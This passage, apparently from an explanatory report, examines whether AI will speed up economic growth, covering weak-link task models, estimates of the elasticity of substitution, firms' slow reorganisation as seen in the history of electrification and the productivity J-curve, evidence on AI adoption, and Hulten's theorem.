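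Even with a permanent limit on growth, output could still rise greatly. Suppose machines did 95% of tasks for free, up from 81% in 2023, and all workers concentrated on the rest. With σ = 0.3 and people equally productive at every task, output would be about 8.5 times its 2023 level.

Whether growth explodes depends on how much a 1% increase in research spending eventually raises income per person. Jones and Tonetti approximate this percentage with

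Φ ≈ (worker improvement + automation rate / (1−σ)) / output growth

If Φ is above 1, each round of the feedback loop is larger than the one before. In the slower simulation, workers improve by 0.5% a year, the automation rate is 1.7% and output grows by 3%, so Φ is about 1 (0.95 in the full calculation). In the faster one, the automation rate is about 4%, so Φ is about 2.

The slower simulation is therefore very close to the threshold. With σ = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the approximation gives 1.3, and growth would eventually explode. With σ = 0.2, it gives 0.88, and growth would level off at about 7% a year in the distant future. The prediction of slow growth over the next few decades is much more secure than any prediction about whether growth eventually explodes.

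In his journal essay, Jones expects a future somewhere between business as usual and a dramatic acceleration. He thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of the weak links. Anthropic approached him about a job when the essay was already in proof, and he became a paid employee on 30 June 2026. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* confirms that he is on leave from Stanford to work at The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. The job is therefore unlikely to have influenced the essay, but his later work on the subject comes from someone with a financial interest in AI.

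### Can firms change the list of tasks?

The model has a fixed list of tasks, although some tasks, such as repairing computers, did not exist in 1900. Jones and Tonetti treat new methods as better ways of doing old tasks. Tilling, for example, is the same task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox and a plough, or with a satellite-guided tractor. They also explain that adding tasks to the model would be awkward because, when every task is essential, each new one can hold up production. They tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and it gave many of the same predictions.

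A more serious problem with the CES formula is that firms can stop doing a task, but with σ below 1 the formula gives zero output if any task is missing. Many customers were content to bank without a branch, so banks did not need a machine that could do everything a branch clerk did.

Suppose customers think a product without the task that improves least is worth 70% as much as the full version. Once that task accounts for more than 30% of the full version's cost, the simpler version is better value. As AI makes the other tasks cheaper, this task's share of the cost rises towards 100%, so the firm will eventually have a reason to drop it. The ChatGPT data cannot show how often this has happened, because the instructions limited the data to tasks that existed both in 1950 and today, which excludes every task firms abandoned in between.

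Some tasks are what the customer is paying for. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A care home that stopped helping such patients would have little left to sell. Bayesian Investor replies that these tasks may resist automation but aren't needed for growth. That would be true if people were happy to buy more of what machines make instead. If they still want care, it takes a growing share of their spending as everything else gets cheaper, as in Baumol's account, and it counts for more in measured growth. So although a weak link in one product can disappear fairly easily, it is harder to remove weak links from the full range of things people want.

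### Is past automation a guide to AI?

Earlier machines did one job each, so automating a new task usually meant inventing a new machine. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that this changed about a decade ago, when AI systems began to transfer what they had learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. The blog expects that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around the end of this decade and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040.

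The disagreement is about the speed of automation. According to the blog, Jones's model would produce the same forecast under the blog's assumptions. The value of σ matters little once no essential task needs a person. But the main evidence offered is the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and the extension to physical work is a prediction. Jones gives self-driving cars as a warning, because the transition to them is still under way more than 20 years after the 2005 driverless-vehicle race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

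Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model for having a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks together, whereas companies would direct their research at whichever task was holding them back. This objection is strong, because a bottleneck task becomes more expensive as the other tasks get cheaper, which raises the reward for automating it. Research on bottlenecks could therefore shorten the long tail of unautomated tasks that slows growth in the simulations. How much depends on why those tasks are still unautomated. Money would help quickly if they needed only moderate effort to automate, but decades of spending on driverless cars show that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution.

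Coey also notes that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and suggests adding digital workers as a third kind of input. But in the formula for a single task, a digital worker is another machine. A billion of them would add little to output if they could do only the tasks that were already cheap. They would change the result if they sped up AI research, as in the models of the previous section, or learned the tasks that people still do.

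Coey's last suggestion is to let people and machines in the model work together on the same task. Jones and Tonetti assume that computers never make workers better at the tasks people still do themselves. If an AI assistant makes a nurse or an electrician faster at the part of the job that only a person can do, the weak link improves, and growth is less constrained than the model implies. Doubling a worker's speed at such a task has the same effect as doubling the number of workers.

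One can expect very capable AI without expecting explosive economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that AI capabilities are already exploding, but consider annual economic growth of 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline than 10% for the next 10 to 15 years. They expect AI to affect GDP with "long and variable lags".

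## What the estimates say about replacing one input with another

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, and their forecast of slow growth depends on that value. Other economists use 0.5, and published estimates labeled σ range from about zero to almost 13. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers use the same name for different quantities.

### Three elasticities called σ

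The elasticity between tasks is the σ of the weak-link models, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The elasticity between capital and labour measures how much firms change the number of machines per worker when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. The elasticity between AI and other inputs measures how much more AI a firm uses when AI gets cheaper. Its value depends on what researchers count as AI and which inputs they compare it with.

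People and machines compete within each task, so capital can replace labour more easily than one task can replace another. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, of which machines do 50 and people do the other 50, and σ between tasks is 0.3. Suppose also that wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines.

- If no task changes hands, firms use slightly less of the work that people do, and machines per worker rise by about 3%. The elasticity between capital and labour is 0.3.
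- If the higher wage leads firms to give one more task to machines, machines do 51 tasks and people 49. Machines per worker rise by about 7%, an elasticity of 0.72.
- If two tasks change hands, machines per worker rise by about 11%, an elasticity of 1.14.

In the last case, capital and labour look like substitutes in national statistics even though every task is still essential. For tasks as similar as these,

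capital-labour elasticity = σ between tasks + response of (machine tasks ÷ human tasks) to a 1% rise in relative wages

The last term is negative only if higher wages make firms hand tasks back to people. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates of the capital-labour elasticity as an upper limit for σ between tasks. They cite Young (2025), who fitted a nested CES function (one CES formula inside another) to US industry data on capital, labour and purchased materials, and found values of 0.4 to 0.5. They also cite a 2022 review by Gechert and colleagues, whose preferred average is 0.3, and a 2021 paper by Oberfield and Raval with values of 0.5 to 0.7.

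By these figures, firms switch little between workers and machines in response to wages. If σ between tasks is 0.3 and the capital-labour elasticity is 0.5, a 10% rise in relative wages moves only about half a task in the example. Firms may still automate quickly when machines improve.

### Substitution between kinds of work

The value of 0.5 that many models of automation use for tasks comes from Humlum's *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (2021). He used records linking Danish firms to their employees between 1995 and 2015, and divided the employees into production workers, tech workers (such as engineers and technicians) and everyone else. He then measured how each firm's mix of these groups responded to their relative wages.

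The effect of wages on hiring is hard to measure because other things change at the same time. For example, a firm whose welders become more productive may both hire more welders and pay them more. Humlum assumed that firms cannot foresee sudden changes in productivity, so last year's wages and staffing cannot reflect this year's surprises. He used those earlier figures to isolate the response to wages, and estimated σ at 0.49. He knew of no earlier estimate of this kind.

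Humlum's three groups are much broader than tasks, and his estimate describes choices inside a manufacturing firm. Customers can also switch between firms. If production workers become expensive, a company that needs few of them can undercut one that needs many, and the industry then uses fewer production workers even if neither company changes its methods. Humlum assumes in his model that a firm loses about 4% of its sales when it raises its price by 1%, so switching between firms could matter a great deal.

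Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2019), in *Changes in Between-Group Inequality*, studied the whole US economy between 1984 and 2003 and got a very different answer. They estimate that σ between 30 occupations is 1.81 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.52), or 2.10 if they allow each occupation its own trend. Both estimates imply that occupations are substitutes.

Both estimates could be right. Thirty occupations include some that are fairly similar, customers can change what they buy, and two decades give everyone time to adjust. The US figure is nearer in scale to a model of national output, and it supports the case for fast growth. But taken literally, a σ above 1 means that an economy with enough of everything else could manage without nurses or electricians. No such economy appears in the data, so 1.81 only describes substitution between occupations when all of them were still in use.

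The confidence interval is wide enough to matter even for explaining the past. Burstein and colleagues tested how much shifts in demand between occupations contributed to the roughly 15% rise in the pay gap between more and less educated workers over the period. At σ = 1.10, these shifts added about 14 percentage points to the gap, and at 2.52 they slightly reduced it.

### A direct estimate for AI capital

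Two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland have estimated σ for AI itself. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, combine inputs in layers, each with its own σ:

1. Workers with a college degree and ordinary equipment form a bundle, with σ = 0.24.
2. AI capital joins that bundle, with σ = 0.89.
3. The result combines with workers who have no degree, with σ = 2.7.

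Buildings enter separately, in Cobb-Douglas form. The second layer is

H = [0.976 × S^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.024 × X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where S is the bundle of skilled labour and equipment, X is AI capital, and H is what they produce together. Each input is measured relative to its average over the sample. Since σ is below 1, AI complements skilled workers and their equipment taken together.

AI's weight of 0.024 limits output much more than the σ of 0.89 does. With equal weights, that σ would allow H to grow several hundredfold as AI capital increased without limit. With a weight of 0.024, unlimited AI capital raises H by a little over 20%, and total output by 11% to 12%, if nothing else changes. The weight is small because firms had little AI hardware in the years the data cover, and there is no reason to expect it to stay the same as AI becomes able to do more work.

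Luduvice and Pinheiro show the role of AI's weight in production with two experiments. Halving the price of AI capital increases its quantity by 89% and output by 1.0% in the long run. Doubling AI's weight without changing its price reduces output by 1.9%, because production then relies more on an input that is still scarce. They compare the second experiment to chief executives promoting wider use of AI. The result fits a firm that adopts AI because its managers insist. But a firm free to keep its old methods would not choose a change that lowered its output, so the experiment is a poor guide to what happens when AI becomes useful for more tasks.

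Their definition of AI is also narrow. It covers only accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. Using Epoch AI's chip database, they estimate that the price buyers pay for a given combination of speed, memory and power use fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year. By their measure, the stock of AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, in 2019 dollars.

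That series is too short to estimate the whole production function, so Luduvice and Pinheiro estimated σ using official figures for all computers and related equipment, and added the conditions specific to AI only from 2013. Their chip prices help to identify σ in those later years, but the quantity of capital still includes ordinary office computers. The statistical uncertainty is small by comparison, with σ between about 0.84 and 0.96 even after allowing for uncertainty in two values they took from elsewhere. This range does not account for uncertainty about whether office computers are a good stand-in for AI.

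The chip price index also leaves out trained models and better algorithms. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI answers of a given quality fell about 94% a year, which is much faster than chip prices fell. In a CES function, a 1% fall in the price of AI relative to the other input changes relative spending on AI by (σ − 1)%. If the true price of AI fell faster than the chip index, the same change in spending implies a σ closer to 1, but still on the same side of 1.

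A changing weight is a bigger problem. If AI became useful for more work during the sample period, firms would have spent more on it at any price. A formula with a fixed weight would attribute that extra spending to cheaper chips and overestimate σ. The true σ might then be lower than 0.89, while the gains from AI would be larger than the formula implies because AI's weight was growing.

### Evidence that computers and AI replace labour

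Jerbashian, in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, also uses a nested CES function, but he groups information and communication technology with intellectual property and compares the combination with labour. In nine European countries between 1996 and 2020, this combined capital was a substitute for labour, while traditional capital was a complement. If AI resembles software more than it resembles servers, his result may be the better guide, and it suggests that AI would replace labour. Jerbashian also finds that σ rose until 2008 and fell afterwards, which is a problem for any forecast that holds it constant.

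Estimates for robots are closer to the level of single tasks. Adachi estimated that robots replace workers in production and transport occupations more easily than capital goods in general do. A 10% fall in the cost of using robots was associated with a 1.2% fall in US wages in these occupations.

The most direct evidence of AI replacing another input comes from company spending. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works, to follow firms that were hiring freelancers through websites such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT came out. By the third quarter of 2025, these websites' share of the firms' total spending had fallen from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from zero to 2.85%. The firms that had relied most on freelancers spent only 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from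 freelance spending.

The 3 cents is a ratio of two changes in spending, so calculating σ from it would also require knowing how much the price of AI changed. It may also overstate the saving. The figure was 30 cents in the next most exposed group, and Stevens had no data on what firms spent on their own engineers to make AI work. The most exposed firms had been spending unusually heavily on freelancers in late 2021, so part of the later decline may have been a return to normal.

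Still, the evidence fits the two-level model of the previous section, in which AI replaces people within a task while tasks complement one another. The freelance data show replacement within tasks, and the Cleveland estimate averages both effects, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

### Remote work and the reply

Matthew Barnett arrived at a much higher σ in Epoch AI's *consequences of automating remote work* (2025). He divided work into tasks people can do from home with a computer and tasks they cannot, and asked what would happen if AI did all the remote ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classed 34% of the tasks in a US government database of occupations as remote.

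Barnett used the pandemic as evidence on σ, the elasticity of substitution, between remote and in-person work. About a third of US workers moved to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, even though millions of people had stopped working. He reasoned that output would have fallen much further if remote work were a poor replacement for in-person work. He fitted a CES function to US data since 2008 and estimated σ at 12.9, but says to take that number "with a huge grain of salt".

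He also considered the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour as a rough proxy. A review of 682 estimates found that most lay between 1 and 3, but that the true value was probably closer to 4 because journals had favoured low results. For a pessimistic case he chose 0.5, a value economists use for food and other goods. He then assumed that AI increases remote work 100- to 1,000-fold and that half of the displaced workers move to other jobs. GDP roughly doubles at σ = 0.5 and grows more than tenfold at σ = 10, which he considers more likely.

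The pandemic is weak evidence for such a high σ, because it mostly moved the same tasks from offices to homes rather than replacing in-person work, such as bricklaying, with remote work. Epoch AI's article acknowledges that many office tasks may already have been suitable for remote work, but argues that the gains would still be large because the remote share would then be higher. That is true, but the forecast still changes a lot. With a remote share of 60% and σ = 0.5, GDP could rise at most about 4.4 times if half of the displaced workers moved, and it could not rise tenfold however many moved.

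A published reply makes the deeper objection that even if σ were 10 today, it could fall sharply as remote work became abundant. In its example, an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm each need both remote and in-person work and can hardly substitute one for the other, but customers switch easily between the two firms' products. When remote work gets cheaper, so does accounting, and customers buy more of it, which looks like easy substitution in national data. Eventually the accountants have all the remote work they can use, and in-person work limits their output too. The economy's σ is a weighted average of the values within firms and between their products, and the weight shifts towards the low values within firms.

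In one version, σ starts slightly above 10, but output never gets much beyond 2.3 times its original level. With σ fixed at 10, a thousandfold increase in remote work would have raised output about 300-fold. In another version, where accounting needs hardly any in-person work, output still rises 50-fold. The reply therefore only partly supports the weak-link side. A bottleneck is possible even if σ is high today, but whether there is one depends on how much in-person work the most digital industries can't do without, which the national average doesn't show.

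The reply also points out that the tasks that went online in 2020 were the easiest to move, and that government spending supported output. It also disputes 0.5 as a lower limit, because a 2017 study by Enghin Atalay estimated a value much closer to zero for the elasticity between the supplies that US industries buy from one another.

### How far a forecast can stretch an estimate

All these estimates come from modest changes. The pay gap that Burstein and colleagues studied widened by 15% in 19 years, while forecasts for AI involve increases of a hundredfold or more. Take Barnett's 34% as the initial income share of remote work, hold all other work fixed, and increase the quantity of remote work:

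| Remote work | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1.5 | Income share of remote work, σ = 0.5 | Income share of remote work, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 34% | 34% |
| 10% more | 1.03 | 1.03 | 32% | 35% |
| Twice as much | 1.20 | 1.29 | 20% | 39% |
| 100 times as much | 1.51 | 11.2 | 0.5% | 71% |

If the hundredfold increase took ten years, output would grow by about 4% a year at σ = 0.5 and 27% a year at σ = 1.5. But σ hardly matters for a 10% increase, as in the first section's example, so it is difficult to tell from past output figures which growth rate to expect.

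The share of income going to automated work is a better early sign of σ than GDP growth, because it differs sooner between low and high values of σ. When remote work doubles, its share of income falls to 20% with the lower σ and rises to 39% with the higher σ. The share can still be misleading if people keep finding new uses for AI.

The conclusion can also depend on which input is chosen, as it did in Whitfill and Wu's estimates for the AI laboratories. Firms substitute more easily when they have longer to adjust, so low estimates from yearly data may understate how easily they could substitute in the distant future. High estimates may no longer hold once a bottleneck appears.

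A σ taken from one model can also be wrong for another. In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks can move from people to machines, so capital already replaces labour more easily than the σ of 0.3 between tasks suggests. Raising that 0.3 because firms will automate more in the long run would count that automation twice. Barnett's formula has only two inputs and doesn't model tasks separately, so its σ has to include any movement of tasks from people to machines. A σ of 0.5 is therefore a more pessimistic assumption in his formula than in their model.

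## Why firms must reorganise before AI pays, and how long that takes

A law firm that buys an AI model for drafting contracts gets little from it at first. Someone has to put the firm's old contracts into a form the model can search, and the partners have to decide which clauses a junior lawyer may approve alone. Staff need practice in spotting the model's mistakes. The firm may also have to change what it sells, because faster drafting reduces its income if it bills by the hour. Economists call this complementary investment, meaning spending on the procedures, data systems, training, management and changed products that make a new technology useful. American factories took about 40 years to make such changes for electricity.

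### How electric motors changed factories

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how manufacturers replaced this system:

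1. From 1883, some factories used an electric motor in place of the steam engine and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms in 1895.
2. In the 1890s, factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. A department could then face any direction and stop without stopping the others.
3. A few manufacturers in the 1890s, and many more in the 1920s, put a motor on every machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor because the shafts were gone.

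Factories that switched to electricity saved little on fuel. Motors that each drove a group of machines typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so total costs fell by less than 1%. Manufacturers who gave each machine its own motor often reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from engineers' meetings, where satisfied users were probably overrepresented, but even a quarter of the reported gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved. Spending on electricity is still a poor guide to its importance. Electricity generation is only about 2% of UK GDP, as Diane Coyle points out in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026).

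Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over half in 1919 and about 78% in 1929. Productivity responded late. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that last decade, according to figures in Devine's article, manufacturing output rose 64% while hours worked fell 5% and capital grew only 8%.

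Factory owners had good reasons to wait. Their old buildings still worked, so replacing them did not pay, and adding motors to an old layout gave only part of the benefit. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917. In the 1920s, when investment conditions were good, firms built single-storey factories designed for the new motors.

David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. These changes led firms to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. But productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more. Both facts are consistent with a large role for electric motors.

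### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment distorts productivity statistics because official accounts miss much of what it creates. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show that measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it, roughly tracing a J.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. To start using AI, it takes some of them off production to write procedures, organise data and train colleagues. Every $1 million of this work creates know-how that raises output by $200,000 in every later year and, for simplicity, never goes out of date.

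| Year | Workers reorganising | Goods produced | Know-how created | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10.0m | – | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | $9.2m | $1.0m | 92 |
| 3 | 5 | $9.9m | $0.5m | 99 |
| 4 | 0 | $10.5m | – | 105 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10%, then rises to 5% above where it started. If a statistician counted the know-how as output when workers created it and as capital when the firm used it, they would find no change in total factor productivity (TFP) in any year. The delay still matters to the owners, because the firm's total production since the start doesn't catch up with what it would have been without AI until year 7.

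Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a formula for the error in the growth rate:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = hidden investment per recorded dollar × recorded investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Suppose firms spend $3 on unrecorded know-how for each dollar of recorded AI investment, recorded investment is 1% of output, and investment grows 30 percentage points a year faster than the accumulated stock. Official figures then understate productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points a year. When investment grows more slowly than the stock, official figures overstate it. The error disappears once both grow at the same rate.

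Researchers estimate the hidden investment by comparing companies' recorded assets with their stock market values. If a company is worth several dollars for each dollar of recorded assets, they attribute the excess to unrecorded assets and the cost of installing new assets. The weakness of this method is that market power and investors' optimism also raise share prices.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 if hidden investment in computer hardware and software is included. The published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), puts the gap at 15.9% at the end of 2017. These estimates imply that official figures understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Firms had been buying computers for decades by then, so the first half of a J-curve can last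 for decades.

AI investment was too small to have the same effect in those years. US growth averaged 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007 and 2.17% from 2010 to 2017. To explain that difference, hidden AI investment would have had to be about $107 billion a year, or 2.7 to 4.1 times the amount recorded in 2016. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this ratio plausible for 2017, but recorded AI investment had been far smaller a few years earlier.

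Weak productivity figures do not show that a firm is on a J-curve and will gain later. A firm loses output while its staff work on a reorganisation, whether or not the reorganisation eventually succeeds.

### What happened in firms that adopted AI

American manufacturers that adopted AI had real losses as well as unmeasured investment. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, from surveys that MIT Sloan says covered tens of thousands of manufacturers. Firms that began using industrial AI became less productive at first. They accumulated unfinished goods, bought robots and cut staff. Their profitability also fell, according to the Census Bureau's edition of the paper.

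Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average. A new adopter should expect less than that average, because it leaves out the firms that didn't get through. The data also predate today's language models, which office staff can use without changing a production line.

For newer tools, the most detailed evidence comes from software companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed about 300 million work events, such as code submissions and meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security and legal approval took much longer at some than at others. The paper compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes at firms that adopted it later or never did. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without AI.

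Chen and Stratton found that coding agents raised the number of lines of code written by 30% and submissions for review by 23%. The small increase in finished pieces of work was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they can rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more code went back for revision. They also found no effect on total employment and can rule out a fall of more than 2.9%.

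Even a perfectly organised firm would have had part of this shortfall. If coding and reviewing mattered equally and reviewers handled no more than before, 30% more code would raise output by 13% in the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5. The extra revisions could explain why the actual gain was smaller. Agents were also new when the data ended, so many of these firms, like factories that put an electric motor on the old shaft, had probably sped up one step without changing the rest of the process.

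Firms built around AI from the start have no old process to change. Some of the first factories designed for electric power were also newly built. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites a study by Kim and Koning in which start-ups built around AI employed 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time and had fewer layers of management. The comparison does not prove that AI caused the difference, since founders who choose AI may also prefer small teams or work in industries that need fewer people.

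### How many firms use AI, and for how much of their work

A survey of whether firms use AI counts a company where one person tried it the same as a company that uses it throughout its work. Diffusion is a stricter measure, defined as the share of the work AI could do that people actually do with it. If a quarter of firms each use AI for a tenth of the suitable work, the survey figure would be 25%, but diffusion would be only 2.5%. If those same firms began using it for half of the suitable work, diffusion would grow fivefold without any new adopters.

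*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of manufacturing plants used some AI in 2021, based on a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. The figure was far lower when weighted by how intensively plants used AI. *Should AI stay or should AI go?* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues) cites another Census Bureau survey, from early 2024, in which fewer than 5% of US firms reported using AI. The surveys covered different businesses and probably different technologies, so the lower figure does not mean that adoption fell.

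Both figures are now old, and both count users. The more recent data from Ramp and Anthropic, discussed earlier, come closer to measuring how much firms use AI, but they cover only particular firms. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI did with little supervision rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in five months of 2026. AI use can therefore grow quickly in a firm whose staff know the technology well and work almost entirely on computers, but few firms are like that. Ramp's spending data are also an imperfect measure of work, because AI can do a lot of work for very little money.

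Even an accurate figure for how widely AI has spread would not measure how far firms have reorganised. In 1919, electric motors supplied more than half of manufacturing's power capacity, but many still turned shafts, and the surge in productivity was only beginning.

### Two thresholds: competence and coordination

So far, people have done most of the reorganising. If AI agents could organise themselves, some firms might skip much of it. Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind model this possibility by separating competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination (the ability to work productively with others).

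An AI that outperforms each of a firm's employees can't necessarily replace the firm. In one example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. Both tasks are essential, and the weak-link formula with σ = 0.5 gives either specialist alone a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both scores 5. An AI that scores 4 at both tasks would easily beat every individual, but a group of such AIs would produce less than a mixed human team of the same size that coordinated equally well.

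Their formula for a firm with m members, human or AI, is

output per member = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

L is competence and c is coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large in small firms and then levels off. The last factor combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the cost of keeping up with more of them. If c is below 1, the last factor shrinks as the firm grows, so output per member peaks at a size of 1.75/(1−c) − 1. Setting L to 1 gives these results:

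| Coordination (c) | Best size of firm | Output per member at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1.05 | No limit | 8.1 with 1,000 members, 11.5 with a million |

AI crosses the competence threshold when it is better than every person at every task. Costs then fall in firms of all sizes, but the best firm size stays the same because L does not appear in its formula. An industry of small firms therefore keeps its small firms, though its products become cheaper and different people are in demand.

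The coordination threshold is at c = 1. Below it, an industry grows by adding more firms, because an oversized firm loses to smaller rivals. Above it, the larger firm always has lower costs, so in a large enough market a single firm made up entirely of AI agents ends up with nearly all the output. A small improvement in c, from 0.99 to 1.01, can therefore change a whole industry, even though the agents are hardly different.

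How sudden this would be depends on the size of the market. At c = 1.05, doubling the number of agents raises output per agent by only 3.5%, so a giant firm has a modest advantage over a large one. Imas and colleagues prove the abrupt change for a market that grows without limit. They also assume that a firm can rent any number of AI copies at a fixed price and that c stays the same as the firm grows. Chips are scarce, and Trammell describes limits on parallel work in AI research, so both assumptions look doubtful. Imas and colleagues say that their scenarios are not forecasts, and that regulation, limited capacity and competition among AI suppliers would probably prevent such extreme concentration.

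In the model, a small gain in AI's competence can also cause sudden job losses. If people and AI work in separate firms, the gain can make the AI firms cheaper, and all the human firms then close at once. So the contrast between the thresholds is much clearer for firm size than for employment.

Current agents appear to be well below the second threshold. Imas and colleagues cite experiments by Toby Ord in which output grew in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. This power corresponds to c in their formula. At those values, doubling the number of agents raises output by about 40% to 60%. They note that this leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is often why people use many agents. In a summary of the work, Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets.

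AI could also help people coordinate without replacing the firms they work in. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models AI that makes coordination easier, so each manager can oversee more people. A firm could gain from this long before AI agents can run a company themselves, but it would still have to redesign its management.

### Will AI spread faster than electricity did?

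Factory owners needed new buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors, but an office can use a new AI model on the day of its release, with the computers it already has. Staff can give it instructions in ordinary language, and Filippucci and colleagues accept that such user-friendly AI may spread faster than earlier technologies. If existing firms are slow to change, start-ups can compete with them without first paying for a factory.

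Unlike electric motors, AI can also help firms install it. It can write the software that connects a model to a company's records, sort old documents and answer employees' questions about a new procedure. Chen and Stratton's results show that by early 2026 agents produced the code, but people still had to approve it. If agents also became reliable reviewers, the cost of reorganising would fall as AI improved, and experience with electricity would be a poor guide.

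Falling AI prices make little difference to a firm when the expensive part is changing how people work. AI is still a small part of most firms' costs, just as fuel was a tiny part of a factory's costs.

Several obstacles are mostly legal or procedural rather than technical. Software firms already spend time on security checks, legal approval and small trials before they adopt a coding tool. A hospital or bank has more to lose because it may be liable for a mistake that harms a patient or customer. It therefore has reason to keep a person checking until courts and insurers have settled who pays. Where a regulation requires a licensed professional to sign off on a decision, the firm still needs that approval even if the model improves.

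Habits and old equipment also slow firms down. Kristina McElheran, quoted by MIT Sloan, says that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that established firms face the most friction in adopting it. Her survey found that plants with cloud computing were more likely to use AI, while older on-site computer systems did not predict adoption. An old database that still works may therefore delay AI, much as working steam-powered factories delayed electricity. Filippucci and colleagues add that reorganisation needs managerial talent and that specialised technical skills are concentrated in a few firms. For physical work, firms also have to buy robots or other machinery, install it and fit it into production.

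Electric motors took 30 years to go from less than 5% of power capacity to about 78%. At three times that speed, AI would still need a decade to spread as far through the work it can do. That pace seems possible for office work that needs no licence and little equipment, and adoption could be faster where new firms replace old ones. Hospitals, factories and construction are likely to take longer, however quickly the models improve, because they need to get approvals and replace equipment.

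## From savings on tasks to national output, wages and returns to capital

Studies of particular tasks often find that AI saves 20% to 50% of the time people spend on them, while most estimates of its effect on a country's productivity are below one percentage point a year. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* gives both figures. They are compatible because any one task is a small part of a country's spending and firms use AI for it only some of the time. Economists use a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978 to estimate the second kind of figure from the first.

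### Hulten's theorem

Hulten's theorem weights the saving on each task by how much the country spends on it:

TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (task's share of spending × fall in its cost)

Suppose a country spends 2% of its GDP on bookkeeping, and AI cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 30%. The same work then costs 1.4% of GDP, which frees workers and equipment worth 0.6% of GDP. Those resources can produce about that much elsewhere, because in a competitive market an input earns what it adds to output. Total factor productivity (TFP) therefore rises by about 0.6%.

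The formula works without a value for σ between tasks because σ hardly matters when savings are small. When savings are large, the formula is only an approximation, since spending shifts between tasks as their costs change. It also assumes the freed workers find other work, and it leaves out anything AI does besides making existing tasks cheaper.

### One formula, a tenfold disagreement

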